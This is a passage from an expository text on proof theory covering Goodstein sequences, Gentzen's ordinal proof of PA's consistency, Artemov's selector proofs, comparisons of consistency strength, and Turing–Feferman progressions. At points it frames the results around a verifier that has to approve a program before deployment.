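Other bases work the same way, except that a power may also be multiplied by a number smaller than the base. In base 3, for example, 34 is 3^3 + 2·3 + 1.

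A Goodstein sequence begins with any number written in hereditary base 2. To get the next term, we change every 2 to a 3 and subtract 1. We then write the result in hereditary base 3, change every 3 to a 4 and subtract 1 again. The base goes up by one at each step, and the sequence ends if a term is 0.

The sequence from 3 is short, with terms 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. In base 2, 3 is 2 + 1. Changing the base to 3 gives 3 + 1, and subtracting 1 leaves 3. This 3 is now equal to the base, so changing the base to 4 turns it into 4, and subtracting 1 leaves 3 again. Since 3 is smaller than the new base, further base changes have no effect, and the sequence falls by 1 at each step until it reaches 0.

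The sequence from 4 starts like this:

| Base | Term | Hereditary notation | With ω in place of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2^2 | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |
| 7 | 109 | 2·7² + 7 + 4 | ω²·2 + ω + 4 |

According to Kirby and Paris, the Goodstein sequence starting from 4 first reaches 0 after 3·2^402,653,211 − 3 steps, a number with more than 121 million digits. In *Goodstein's function*, Caicedo (2007) gives a figure one higher because he counts the starting number as term 1. He adds that the number of digits in the figure for 5 is far larger than the figure for 4 itself.

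### Why every sequence ends

The last column of the table shows why the sequence from 4 must end. The terms grow, but the ordinals fall at every step.

Changing the base does not affect the ordinal, because ω replaces the base whatever the base is. For example, the term 60 is 2·5² + 2·5, so its ordinal is ω²·2 + ω·2. Changing each 5 to a 6 gives 84, or 2·6² + 2·6, which has the same ordinal. Subtracting 1 then gives 83, or 2·6² + 6 + 5, and the ordinal falls to ω²·2 + ω + 5 because a 5 has replaced one copy of ω.

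Subtracting 1 always lowers the ordinal. *Goodstein's theorem revisited* (Rathjen, 2014) describes the reason as Goodstein's main insight, which is that we compare two ordinals below ε0 by the same rule as two numbers in the same hereditary base. The smaller number therefore has the smaller ordinal. If a Goodstein sequence never reached 0, its ordinals would descend forever, which is impossible.

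This argument works however fast the base grows, and Goodstein's theorem allowed any sequence of bases that never decreases. Rathjen recounts that the first version of Goodstein's paper also claimed that number theory could not prove the theorem. Paul Bernays, the referee, pointed out that a theory like PA cannot state a theorem about all sequences of bases, because it has no variables for sequences. Goodstein removed the claim. He could have kept it by considering only sequences of bases that a program can compute using loops whose lengths are set before they start, since PA can express that version and Gentzen's work implies that PA cannot prove it.

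### What PA can prove about them

Goodstein's theorem, for sequences whose base increases by one at each step, is the Π2 claim that for every m, there is a step at which the sequence starting from m reaches 0. Kirby and Paris showed that PA does not prove it.

PA proves each case. One way is to run the sequence from m until it ends and turn the calculation into a proof, but for m = 4 nobody could write this proof down. A much shorter proof uses induction along the ordinals. PA can justify this induction up to ω^ω, or up to any other particular ordinal below ε0, which is enough for any one starting number. Taller towers of ω require induction axioms for more complicated formulas. Kirby and Paris worked out how much induction is needed when a sequence may start in any base n. IΣ1, which has induction only for Σ1 formulas, proves for each fixed exponent p that all sequences from numbers below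 n^p end, but it does not prove this for all numbers below n^n. Each further level of induction adds one exponent to the tower in these bounds.

The ordinal proofs follow a single recipe, which PA can describe. Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, shows that PA proves

for all m: Prov(PA, "the sequence from m reaches 0").

Even elementary arithmetic proves this. So PA can establish, in one finite proof, that it has a proof for every case.

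Gadsby also explains why PA cannot prove the general claim. PA proves uniform reflection for any finite set of its own axioms, so if all the proofs in the recipe used the same finite set, PA could prove that every sequence ends. But larger starting numbers need stronger induction axioms, and no finite set is enough for all of them.

### Growth rates

The lengths of the sequences give another explanation. A program can run the sequence from n and report its length, G(n). If PA proved that every sequence ends, it would also prove that this program always gives an answer. A function is provably total in PA if PA proves that some program for it gives an answer for every input. There is a limit on how fast such functions can grow.

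To state the limit, we need a scale of fast-growing functions with one function for each ordinal below ε0:

- F(0, n) = n + 1.
- To find F(α + 1, n), start with n and apply the function F(α, ·) n times.
- If α has no immediate predecessor, choose a standard sequence of ordinals that climbs towards α, and let F(α, n) use the nth of them. For example, F(ω, n) = F(n, n).

The functions soon become very large. F(1, n) is 2n, F(2, n) is n·2ⁿ, and F(3, n) is larger than a tower of n twos. Stanley Wainer proved that for every function provably total in PA, some F(α, ·) with α below ε0 eventually overtakes it.

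Caicedo calculates G on the same scale:

- G(4) = F(ω, 3) − 2
- G(16) = F(ω^ω, 3) − 2
- G(65,536) = F(ω^(ω^ω), 3) − 2

As the starting numbers increase, the ordinals climb through all the towers below ε0. G therefore eventually overtakes every function on the scale, and PA cannot prove that G is total. The deadlines from the previous section do not help, because G outgrows every deadline that PA can prove computable for all n.

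Rathjen's proof connects the result to Gödel's theorem instead. If a program with loops of preset length listed an infinite descending sequence of ordinals below ε0, we could insert extra ordinals to slow the descent until the coefficients in each ordinal were small compared with its position in the list. Replacing ω in each ordinal with the current base would then give a sequence of positive numbers, and some Goodstein sequence would always stay at or above them, so it would never end. This argument can be formalized in PA. So if PA proved Goodstein's theorem, it would prove that no such descending sequence exists, and by Gentzen's consistency proof it would also prove Con(PA).

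Kirby and Paris found the same behaviour in a game between Hercules and a hydra. The hydra is a finite tree whose heads are the tips of its branches. At stage n, Hercules cuts off one head. If the head was attached directly to the root, nothing grows back. Otherwise, consider the node where the head was attached and the segment that joins it to the next node towards the root. The hydra grows n new copies of everything that remains above that segment, all attached to the lower node. Hercules wins if only the root is left, and he always does, however badly he plays, because each cut lowers an ordinal that describes the tree. PA can express the claim that every computable strategy wins, but cannot prove it. For one particular strategy, even battles against hydras only two segments high can last so long that no program whose loops run a preset number of times can compute their length.

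### Which assumption closes the gap

PA proves that every instance of the Σ1 formula "the sequence from m reaches 0" is provable in PA. Adding uniform reflection for Σ1 formulas to PA therefore yields the general claim immediately.

Nothing weaker than the reflection principle is enough to prove Goodstein's theorem, because the theorem implies the principle. Rathjen's argument uses the theorem to show that no program with preset loops lists an infinite descending sequence below ε0. PRA can then derive reflection for the Π2 theorems of PA, as *A Uniform Characterization of Σ₁-Reflection over the Fragments of Peano Arithmetic* (2015) notes. Taranovsky (2006), in *Goodstein's Theorem and Pi^1_1 comprehension*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, states that over PRA, Goodstein's theorem is equivalent to the Σ1-soundness of PA. *Some reflections on the relationship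 between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* (2024) gives the same equivalence over PA for the version in which a program with preset loops chooses the bases.

Adding Con(PA) to PA is not enough to prove Goodstein's theorem. Suppose it were. Then PA alone would prove that, for every m, either the sequence from m ends or PA is inconsistent. Now take a program that runs the sequence from m while also searching for a PA proof of 0 = 1, and stops when either task finishes. PA would prove that this program always stops. But PA is consistent, so the search never succeeds, and the program stops only when the sequence ends. PA would therefore prove that a program computing G is total, which contradicts the limit on growth. *A mathematical commitment without computational strength* (2020) relies on the more general fact that adding true Σ2 sentences (which include all true Π1 sentences)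 to PA yields no new provably total functions.

Stronger verifiers prove Goodstein's theorem easily, but they cannot prove that some similar processes always end. *Predicatively unprovable termination of the Ackermannian Goodstein process* (2019) describes a process that writes numbers using the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. All its sequences end, but predicative methods, which avoid defining a set by reference to a collection that includes it, cannot prove this.

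### No theory can always generalize from its own proofs

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked whether a theory could avoid this gap by proving a claim whenever it proved that it could prove every instance of the claim. The question arose in their work on AI systems that may act only when they have proved a specified condition. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, answers that no theory can do this if it is consistent, contains PA and has axioms that a computer can list.

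The proof uses the claim A(g) that g is not the code of a proof in S of 0 = 1. It works inside S with an arbitrary number g.

- If g is not the code of such a proof, a finite calculation confirms this, so S proves A(g).
- If g is the code of such a proof, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(g).

Either way, S proves A(g). S can carry out this reasoning for all g at once, so it proves "for all g, S proves A(g)". If S could always generalize, it would also prove "for all g, A(g)", which is Con(S). Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out.

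Suppose a server answers request n by running the Goodstein sequence from n and reporting its length. Given any particular n, a verifier that reasons in PA can prove in advance that the run will end, using an ordinal proof that for small n is vastly shorter than the run. Before any requests arrive, it can also prove that it will always be able to do this, but it cannot prove that the server answers every request. As with proofs converted from WKL0 to PRA, this limit matters only to a verifier that has to approve the server once, before deployment.

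Weaver suggests that a machine should be able to treat a proof of "for all n, I can prove A(n)" as permission to do whatever "for all n, A(n)" would permit. This changes the machine's rule for acting but not its theory. However, the theory must be trustworthy. PA + ¬Con(PA) proves that PA is inconsistent, so it proves that it is itself inconsistent and can therefore prove every sentence. A machine that reasoned in this theory under Weaver's rule could take any action. The rule is safe if the theory is Σ1-sound, but the machine cannot prove that its own theory is Σ1-sound.

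### Artemov's case that PA proves its own consistency

Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, thinks that a uniform method for proving each instance is all that a consistency proof should have to provide. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, attributes this standard to Hilbert. On this reading, the consistency of a theory is an infinite series of statements, one for each derivation D, that D does not contain a contradiction. A proof of consistency has two parts:

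- a procedure that takes any D and produces a proof that D is free of contradictions;
- a proof that the procedure works for every D.

Artemov calls the combination a selector proof, and he constructs one for PA's consistency within PA. PA can define truth for sentences up to any fixed level of complexity, but not for all arithmetical sentences at once, so it cannot formalize the usual argument for consistency, that the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth. Given a derivation D, Artemov's procedure calculates a bound on the complexity of the formulas in D, picks the truth definition for that level, and produces a PA proof that every line of D is true by this definition. Since 0 = 1 is false by that definition, D does not end in 0 = 1. PA also proves that the procedure succeeds for every derivation.

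Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, rejects the usual lesson of Gödel's second theorem, that no consistent system can prove its own consistency. He accepts the theorem and agrees that PA does not prove the single sentence Con(PA), but argues that this sentence is stronger than consistency. PA has non-standard models, which satisfy its axioms but contain extra, infinitely large "numbers". Con(PA) fails in some of these models because an extra number counts as a proof of 0 = 1, although it corresponds to no real derivation. He treats other claims the same way, and includes Goodstein's theorem among those that PA can prove about itself by selector proofs.

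One objection is that such a certificate might be worthless, because Weaver's two cases also give a selector proof. If g is not a proof of 0 = 1, the selector confirms this by calculation, and if it is, the selector uses the contradiction to prove whatever is needed. PA proves that this procedure always succeeds, but that gives no reason to think PA is consistent. Artemov agrees and calls such selectors "gerrymandered". He requires that a selector come from a convincing informal proof, whose formal version then shows that it uses no assumptions beyond PA's. Artemov answers the complaint that this brings in informal judgement by saying that Gödel's side needs it too, since someone has to judge that Con(PA) expresses consistency and that Rosser's provable variant does not.

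The reply about Rosser is fair, but it means that the proof persuades through its informal argument, which requires the reader to accept PA's axioms, including induction for formulas of every complexity. Artemov also answers the objection that an inconsistent theory would prove its own consistency too, saying that the informal proof would fail for such a theory. But a verifier that can only check formal certificates cannot tell whether the certificate came from a consistent theory or an inconsistent one.

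The method does not tacitly use an infinite rule of inference, which would pass from a proof of each instance to the general statement, because Artemov never draws the general conclusion. Selector proofs add no theorems to PA. If PA proves that the procedure yields a proof of every instance, it follows only that PA proves each instance.

Gadsby takes no side on what consistency means, but he determines exactly what selector proofs can establish. For a checkable property A(n), PA has a selector proof covering every n if and only if PA proves

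Con(PA) → for all n: A(n).

Suppose PA has a selector proof that a program has not output X by step n, for each n. A verifier still has to assume Con(PA), or something that serves the same purpose, to conclude that the program never outputs X. When A(n) is "n is not a proof of 0 = 1", the displayed implication is the triviality that Con(PA) implies Con(PA). This is strong evidence that Artemov's result, although correct, does not give a verifier the kind of trust it lacked. The verifier could already check whether a particular PA proof it holds ends in 0 = 1, but it needed assurance about proofs it has not seen.

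Artemov says that his result removes a supposed logical barrier to self-verifying AI. There was already no such barrier to checking individual derivations. The result also doesn't help the verifier of the Goodstein server with approval in advance, since that verifier already had a selector proof.

By the same equivalence, PA has a selector proof of another theory's consistency exactly when PA proves that the theory is consistent if PA is. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently observed in 2019 that this excludes PA + Con(PA) and everything stronger. Some theories slightly stronger than PA qualify. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Anton Freund and Fedor Pakhomov, 2017) treats one of them, formed by adding to PA a weakened consistency statement that takes in the axioms of PA extremely slowly. Artemov reports that Harald Grobner extended selector proofs to set theory in 2026.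 In the same year, Bryan Ford added a rule to a different system of arithmetic that lets it derive the general consistency sentence but also makes the system stronger.

PA cannot always prove even the weaker assurance that a proof exists for each case. Suppose that on request n the server finds the length of the Goodstein sequence from n, then runs a second sequence starting from that length. Every run still ends, and PA proves this for each n, if only by an unimaginably long calculation. But Gadsby's bound on growth implies that PA cannot prove that it has a proof for every n. The verifier would need the length of the first sequence to choose the right ordinal proof for the second, and PA cannot prove that this length always exists.

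## Measuring strength by ordinals

In PA, one can use ordinals below ε0 to prove that particular Goodstein sequences end. Gentzen assigned the same ordinals to PA's proofs to show that none of them ends in a contradiction.

### Gentzen's consistency proof

Gentzen published his proof in 1936, after Paul Bernays had objected to a method in an earlier draft. A second version, from 1938, shows how to turn any PA proof of 0 = 1 into a simpler one.

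Two features make it hard to see whether a PA proof could end in 0 = 1: induction, and lemmas more complicated than the conclusion, such as a lemma about all numbers in a proof about the number 7. A proof with neither would contain only claims about particular numbers. Its axioms would be true by calculation and its rules would preserve truth, so the last line could not be 0 = 1.

The argument has five steps.

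1. Give every PA proof an ordinal. A single axiom gets 1. Combining two proofs adds their ordinals, an induction moves the result up to a higher power of ω, and a complicated lemma puts it in the exponent of a further ω. Because a proof is finite, its ordinal lies below some tower of ω's, and so below ε0.
2. Remove an induction. Suppose the proof uses induction to get from φ(0) to φ(5). We can replace the induction with five copies of the argument that leads from φ(k) to φ(k + 1). The proof becomes longer, but its ordinal falls. If the argument for one step has ordinal ω² + 3, the induction has ordinal ω³, while five copies add up to only ω²·5 + 15. The same works for any number in place of 5.
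3. Simplify a lemma. Suppose the proof establishes "for all n, ψ(n)" and then applies it to 7. We can use the simpler lemma ψ(7) instead. This may require two copies of a large part of the proof, each slightly simpler than the original. If the original part has ordinal ω⁴ and each copy has ω³, the copies add up to ω³·2, which is still smaller than ω⁴.
4. Repeat. Any proof of 0 = 1 must contain an induction or a complicated lemma, so after some tidying, step 2 or step 3 always applies. The result is again a proof of 0 = 1. A single contradiction would therefore produce an endless series of proofs with ever smaller ordinals.
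5. No sequence of ordinals below ε0 descends forever, so PA has no proof of 0 = 1.

The first four steps only rearrange symbols and compare names of ordinals, and PRA can verify them. PA can verify them too, but it cannot carry out step 5.

Gentzen also showed how PA proves induction up to each particular ordinal below ε0. To show that a property φ holds of every ordinal below ω^α, PA applies induction up to α to a different property of α:

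for every β, if φ holds of all ordinals below β, then φ holds of all ordinals below β + ω^α.

Taking β = 0 then gives the result for φ. The new property has more quantifiers than φ, which is why taller towers need induction for more complicated formulas. PA proofs whose formulas stay below some fixed complexity have ordinals below a fixed tower, so PA can carry out step 5 for them.

### A verifier that does not contain PA

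Gentzen's argument needs only a restricted form of induction along the ordinals, called quantifier-free induction up to ε0. Under this principle, if a checkable property fails for some ordinal below ε0, then there is a least ordinal for which it fails. PRA with this principle ranks above PA in consistency strength, but neither theory contains the other, because PA cannot prove the principle and PRA with the principle cannot prove ordinary induction for every formula.

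A verifier that reasons in PRA with this principle goes beyond PA in only one respect, but it can accept PA's proof that a program never outputs X, even if the proof uses inductions the verifier could not carry out. If it also assumes that no program with loops of preset length lists an infinite descending sequence below ε0, it can accept PA's proofs of Π2 claims, such as "the server answers every request".

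How reassuring this is depends on the verifier's reasons for accepting the principle about ε0. The usual argument starts with ω, moves to ω^ω, and continues through the higher towers. But Gentzen's method for proving induction up to each tower shows that these steps use induction for more and more complicated formulas. Anyone who doubts those induction axioms should also doubt the argument, and needs another reason to believe that descents from ε0 always stop.

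Early readers disagreed about Gentzen's use of induction up to ε0 to prove PA consistent. Hermann Weyl wrote in 1946 that Gentzen had gone beyond the limits Hilbert set. In 1952, Stephen Kleene left it to individual judgement whether such induction counts as finitary. Bernays thought that Hilbert's finitary standard was too narrow and that constructive arguments should be enough. Gentzen's proof is most useful to someone who agrees with Bernays and regards ε0 as a construction they can understand without first accepting all of PA.

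### Ordinals for other theories

A theory that can refer to sets of numbers can state that an ordering is a well-ordering, meaning one with no infinite descending sequence. Such a statement is a Π¹₁ sentence, which states that an arithmetical fact holds for every set of numbers. The length of a well-ordering is an ordinal. The proof-theoretic ordinal of a theory T is the least ordinal at least as long as every computable well-ordering that T proves is well-ordered. Walsh describes this as perhaps the most common of several conflicting definitions. PA cannot state well-ordering claims in this form, but it is assigned ε0, the ordinal of ACA0, because the two theories prove the same theorems about numbers.

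| Theory | What it covers | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| PRA | functions that a program computes with loops of preset length | ω^ω |
| PA | induction for every formula of arithmetic | ε0 |
| ATR0 | sets obtained by repeating an arithmetical definition along any well-ordering | Γ0 |
| Kripke–Platek set theory, with an infinite set | set theory without power sets, in which only simple formulas define new sets | the Bachmann–Howard ordinal |
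| Π¹₁-CA0 | sets of numbers defined by Π¹₁ formulas | ψ0(Ω_ω) |

We need new names for ordinals above ε0, which is the first solution of ω^x = x. The later solutions are ε1, ε2 and so on, through ε_ω and beyond. The first solution of ε_x = x is written φ₂(0). Oswald Veblen's functions φ_α continue this pattern, and each one lists the ordinals that all the earlier functions leave unchanged. Γ0 is the first ordinal x for which φ_x(0) = x, so we cannot reach it by applying these functions to smaller ordinals.

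To name still larger ordinals, proof theorists use a symbol Ω for an ordinal larger than all those they want to name, and a function that turns expressions containing Ω into smaller ordinals. The names are still finite strings that a computer can compare.

These ordinals also show how far apart two theories are. In the family of theories that Pakhomov and Lazar put in linear order, ACA0 comes first, at position 0, and the theory at position α has the proof-theoretic ordinal ε_α. Adding induction for formulas that quantify over sets turns ACA0 into ACA. This apparently small change moves it to position ε0, so its ordinal is ε_ε0. ATR0 is at position Γ0, and its ordinal is also Γ0 because ε_Γ0 = Γ0.

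### Γ0 and predicativity

Many logicians regard Γ0 as the limit of predicative reasoning. A predicative reasoner starts with the natural numbers and defines sets in stages, referring at each stage only to sets from earlier stages. The stages may continue through infinite ordinals, but the reasoner may proceed to stage α only after proving, at an earlier stage, that α is well-ordered.

In the 1960s Solomon Feferman and Kurt Schütte independently showed that the ordinals a predicative reasoner can reach are exactly those below Γ0. Each of these ordinals has a predicative proof that it is well-ordered, but no single predicative proof covers them all, just as no single proof in PA covers all the ordinals below ε0.

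ATR0 is not predicative, since it makes an assumption about all well-orderings at once. Even so, every Π¹₁ sentence it proves also has a predicative proof. A predicative verifier can therefore accept these theorems one at a time without being able to certify ATR0 as a whole, much as a verifier in PRA does with WKL0. Nik Weaver has argued that predicative reasoning goes well beyond Γ0, the limit Feferman and Schütte set for it.

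### How far ordinal analysis has reached

For decades the main goal was full second-order arithmetic, or Z2, which has a set of numbers for every formula in its language, including formulas that quantify over all sets. Π¹₁-CA0 allows only one such quantifier. According to *An ordinal analysis of Π₁-Collection* (2021), Michael Rathjen had analysed a restricted form of the next level. Walsh's survey of natural theories still listed Z2 as out of reach.

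*An ordinal analysis of Π_N-Collection* (Arai 2023) gives an ordinal for Z2. It analyses Kripke–Platek set theory with an added collection axiom. By this axiom, if every member of a set has a partner of some kind, then one set contains a partner for each member. The number N limits how complicated the definition of "partner" may be, and each N has its own system of ordinal names. Any proof in Z2 uses only finitely many axioms, so it can be carried out in the theory for some N. The ordinal of Z2 is therefore the limit of the ordinals for all N. ZFC without the power set axiom has the same ordinal under a closely related definition.

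Towsner's 2024 draft, *Proofs that Modify Proofs*, approaches Z2 independently, using proofs that represent operations on other proofs. It shows that suitable ordinal bounds exist but does not calculate them. Pakhomov and Lazar (October 2026) study much weaker theories, up to the Bachmann–Howard ordinal, but give a new system of names for the ordinals below it. They suggest extending the method to larger parts of second-order arithmetic. Full ZFC still has no explicit ordinal analysis.

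A verifier could in principle use PRA and Arai's ordinals to certify Z2, as Gentzen used ε0 to certify PA. But the argument that these ordinals have no infinite descent is far less elementary. Arai first defines them in an extension of ZFC and then extracts names that a computer can handle. For each N, Z2 proves that the corresponding system is well-ordered, using sets whose definitions become more complicated as N increases. Someone who doubts Z2 is unlikely to find it more obvious that all these systems are well-ordered, so the ordinal gives little new reason to trust the theory, although it is informative about the theory's strength.

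### Artificial orderings

Georg Kreisel showed why the ordinal of T can't be defined more simply as the least ordinal along which induction, together with finitary methods, proves Con(T). A computer works with an ordering of numbers that represents an ordinal, and the choice of ordering can contain information unrelated to its length.

For example, we can order the natural numbers so that a smaller number n comes before a larger number m unless some number up to n codes a PA proof of 0 = 1, in which case m comes before n. PA is consistent, so this is the usual ordering 0, 1, 2 and so on. But if some number p were the first to code such a proof, then p, p + 1, p + 2, … would be an infinite descending sequence. PRA can prove this implication, so PRA together with the claim that the ordering has no infinite descent proves Con(PA), even though the ordering has length only ω.

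The same construction works for ZFC or any other consistent theory, so the simpler definition would never give an ordinal above ω. Walsh also reports a converse by Lev Beklemishev. For any reasonable theory T and any computable ordinal α, however large, there is an ordering of length α along which induction does not help to prove Con(T).

A verifier therefore cannot judge how much a certificate assumes from the length of its ordering. In Kreisel's example, the ordering has length only ω, but the only evident reason to believe it has no infinite descent is that PA is consistent.

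The standard definition avoids this problem because it considers only the lengths of the orderings that T proves well-ordered, so adding one more ordering of length ω makes no difference. But this also makes the measure insensitive to the facts that matter to a verifier. As Walsh notes, the ordinal does not change when we add true Σ¹₁ sentences, which include all true sentences of arithmetic. If ZFC is consistent, ACA0 + Con(ZFC) therefore has the same ordinal as ACA0, namely ε0, even though ACA0 + Con(ZFC) can certify ZFC.

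The standard definition also gives absurd results for theories with false theorems. Let T be ACA0 + ¬Con(PA), which is equiconsistent with PA. Take any computable well-ordering and restrict it to the numbers smaller than the first code of a PA proof of 0 = 1. T proves that such a code exists, so it proves that the restricted ordering is finite and therefore well-ordered. In fact there is no such code, so the restricted ordering is the same as the original. This works for every computable well-ordering, so T's ordinal is as large as a proof-theoretic ordinal can be. The measure is useful only for theories whose Π¹₁ theorems are true, and a verifier would have to establish this first.

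In practice, proof theorists use orderings that seem natural, such as the usual ordering of sums of powers of ω, but no one has a precise definition of "natural". Beklemishev builds the names of ordinals out of consistency statements and stronger reflection principles, so that the names come from the theories themselves. Pakhomov and Lazar obtain their names in a similar way. But Walsh doubts that existing results distinguish Beklemishev's system from rivals that give wrong answers.

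### Is there a single ladder?

Any two ordinals are comparable, so a measure that gives each theory an ordinal puts all theories in a line. Consistency strength does not order all theories this way. Hamkins shows that whenever one extension of PA is strictly weaker than another, there are two theories between them that cannot be compared. This leaves the question of why the theories that mathematicians actually study do seem to be comparable.

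In set theory, measurable cardinals come from questions about measuring sets, Ramsey cardinals from colouring graphs, and compact cardinals from logic with infinitely long formulas. Yet for most pairs of axioms asserting that such large cardinals exist, one proves the consistency of the other. Set theorists have also found that some statements with no obvious connection to large cardinals have exactly the same consistency strength as one of these axioms.

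Hamkins gives several reasons to think this evidence is weaker than it looks. Mathematicians created many large cardinal axioms by strengthening earlier ones, so we should expect these to be ordered by strength. Some basic comparisons remain open, such as how the strength of one supercompact cardinal compares with that of two strongly compact cardinals.

He also points out a bias in the methods. To show that S and T are incomparable, one needs a mathematical structure in which Con(S) holds and Con(T) fails, and another in which the reverse is true. These structures must disagree about arithmetic, but the set theorist's two main tools, forcing and the construction of inner models such as Gödel's L, never change which sentences of arithmetic are true. So these tools can show that two theories are comparable but never that they are incomparable. This is a good explanation of why set theorists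 have not found incomparable pairs, but it does not explain why they have succeeded in comparing so many theories from unrelated fields.

The counterexamples that Hamkins calls cautious enumerations avoid obvious tricks. In one, a program lists the axioms of ZFC but stops if it finds a ZFC proof that ZFC is inconsistent. He argues that this is natural because it is what we would really do. Assuming ZFC + Con(ZFC) is consistent, no such proof exists, and the program lists all the axioms of ZFC. However, ZFC cannot prove that the program never stops. If it did stop, it would have listed only finitely many axioms, and ZFC proves the consistency of any finite set of its axioms. So the claim that the listed theory is consistent is weaker than Con(ZFC).

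A program that also stops for more indirect signs of trouble gives an even weaker theory, and continuing in this way produces an infinite descending sequence. Other stopping rules give incomparable theories. All these programs list the same axioms, so a verifier needs to know how a system generates its axioms as well as what they are. A defender of linearity can reply that a stopping rule adds no mathematical idea to ZFC, but would then have to say what counts as a mathematical idea.

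Walsh tries to replace "natural" with a precise condition on methods of strengthening theories. Adding Con(T) to T is monotone, meaning it gives stronger results when applied to stronger theories. Antonio Montalbán and Walsh proved that no computable monotone method always strengthens a consistent theory while always adding less than its consistency statement. *A note on the consistency operator* (Walsh 2019) concludes that adding consistency is the weakest natural way to strengthen theories uniformly. Methods that use self-referential sentences to produce intermediate theories depend on how the axioms are worded and are not monotone.

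Hamkins replies that set theorists call "there is a supercompact cardinal" natural without regarding it as the output of any uniform method. He adds that one cannot establish the linearity of natural theories by redefining "natural" until the claim is true. He seems right about how set theorists use the word, but the theorem still explains something, since it rules out a large class of possible steps between a theory and its consistency statement.

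Another response is to change the ordering. Walsh (2022), in *A robust proof-theoretic well-ordering*, allows all true Σ¹₁ sentences as assumptions when comparing theories. *The behavior of higher proof theory I* (2024) recounts that three ways of comparing strength, one of which compares proof-theoretic ordinals, then agree for extensions of ACA0 whose Π¹₁ theorems are true. They therefore rank these theories in a linear order with no infinite descent, whether or not anyone considers the theories natural. Jeon and Walsh (2023), in *Generalized ordinal analysis and reflection principles in set theory*, obtain similar results with principles designed for set theory. But an ordering that ignores true Σ¹₁ sentences puts ACA0 and ACA0 + Con(ZFC) at the same level, so a verifier cannot use it to determine which of them can certify ZFC.

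Pakhomov and Lazar's theorem concerns consistency strength itself, and they give a general argument for why a family of theories might be linearly ordered. Suppose that the Π¹₁ theorems of each theory follow from a common base theory plus reflection principles for the weaker members, and that the base theory can prove that two members have the same Π¹₁ theorems when they do. If some members were incomparable, we could choose an incomparable pair as low in the ordering as possible. Any member weaker than one of the pair would also be weaker than the other, so the two would have the same Π¹₁ theorems. That would put them at the same level, contradicting the assumption that they are incomparable.

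John Steel also claims that the stronger of two natural theories proves every arithmetical theorem of the weaker one. This claim matters more for trust, because verifiers with consistent natural theories would then never contradict each other about what a program does. Hamkins offers a counterexample. Let T be ZFC with an inaccessible cardinal. For every arithmetical sentence φ, T proves "if ZFC proves φ, then φ". The theory ZFC + Con(T) ranks above T, but it does not prove this implication when φ is ¬Con(T), because it would then prove its own consistency.

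Steel would not count ZFC + Con(T) as natural. He regards it as a way of using large cardinals without accepting that they exist. But a verifier that reasons in ZFC and learns only that T is consistent has exactly this theory. The theory has greater consistency strength than T but does not prove every arithmetical sentence that T proves.

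## The progressions of Turing and Feferman

Someone who accepts a theory T would normally accept Con(T) too. T + Con(T) is stronger than T, but if it is consistent it cannot prove its own consistency, so the same person can then add Con(T + Con(T)). Turing (1939), in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, continued this process through the infinite ordinals. In 1962 Solomon Feferman showed that a variant of the process eventually proves every true sentence of arithmetic. However, a verifier that tries to learn these truths by repeatedly trusting the theory it already has must choose the right path, which can be as hard as finding out the truth directly.

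### Repeating the step

A consistency progression assigns theories to ordinals as follows:

- T(0) is T.
- T(α + 1) is T(α) + Con(T(α)).
- If λ is an infinite ordinal with no immediate predecessor, such as ω or ω·2, then T(λ) contains the axioms of all the earlier theories. Such an ordinal is a limit.

If T is PA, T(ω) contains the axioms of PA, Con(PA), Con(PA + Con(PA)) and so on. T(ω + 1) adds Con(T(ω)). But T(ω) adds infinitely many axioms to PA, and a sentence of arithmetic can refer to them only through a program that lists them. At each finite stage, the obvious program is the previous one with an axiom added. At ω we need a single program that generates all the earlier ones. Many programs do this, and PA may be unable to prove that two of them produce the same list. The mailing-list discussion *Progressions of theories* points out that what PA can prove about the theory at ω therefore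 depends on what it can prove about the program.

Each theory therefore belongs to a notation for an ordinal, not to the ordinal itself. The usual notations come from O, a system that Alonzo Church and Stephen Kleene developed. One number is the notation for 0. If a is a notation for α, then suc(a) is a notation for α + 1. If a program e outputs notations for larger and larger ordinals, each built from the one before, then lim(e) is a notation for the limit of those ordinals. So ω has a different notation for every program that lists notations for finite ordinals in increasing order.

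We can write down T(a) even when a only looks like a notation, but the resulting theory can be inconsistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* gives an example. A program can refer to its own code, so there is a program e whose first output is suc(lim(e)). T(lim(e)) then includes all the axioms of T(suc(lim(e))), one of which is Con(T(lim(e))). T(lim(e)) therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent.

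### Turing's completeness theorem

Turing proved that for every true Π1 sentence θ, there is a notation a for ω + 1 such that T(a) proves θ. A computer can calculate this notation from θ.

Suppose θ is "this program never outputs X". The proof uses a second program, e, which takes a number n and checks whether the first program has output X by step n. If it has not, e outputs the usual notation for n. If it has, e outputs suc(lim(e)).

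1. If θ is true, e outputs notations for 0, 1, 2 and so on. So lim(e) is a notation for ω, and suc(lim(e)) is a notation for ω + 1.
2. If θ is false, e eventually outputs suc(lim(e)). As in the encyclopedia's example, T(lim(e)) then proves its own consistency and is inconsistent.
3. PA can carry out the argument in step 2, so it proves that if T(lim(e)) is consistent, θ is true.
4. T(suc(lim(e))) has Con(T(lim(e))) as an axiom, so it proves θ.

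This proof doesn't use the infinitely many consistency statements added before ω. According to the encyclopedia, the proof goes as far as ω + 1 only because ω is the first stage where we can list the axioms with an unusual program. If we allowed such a program at the start, one step would be enough. We could list the axioms of T with a program that also adds 0 = 1 if it ever finds that θ is false. When θ is true, the program lists exactly the axioms of T, but the statement that the listed axioms are consistent implies θ. Kreisel's artificial ordering of length ω, which made Con(PA) easy to prove, relied on a similar trick.

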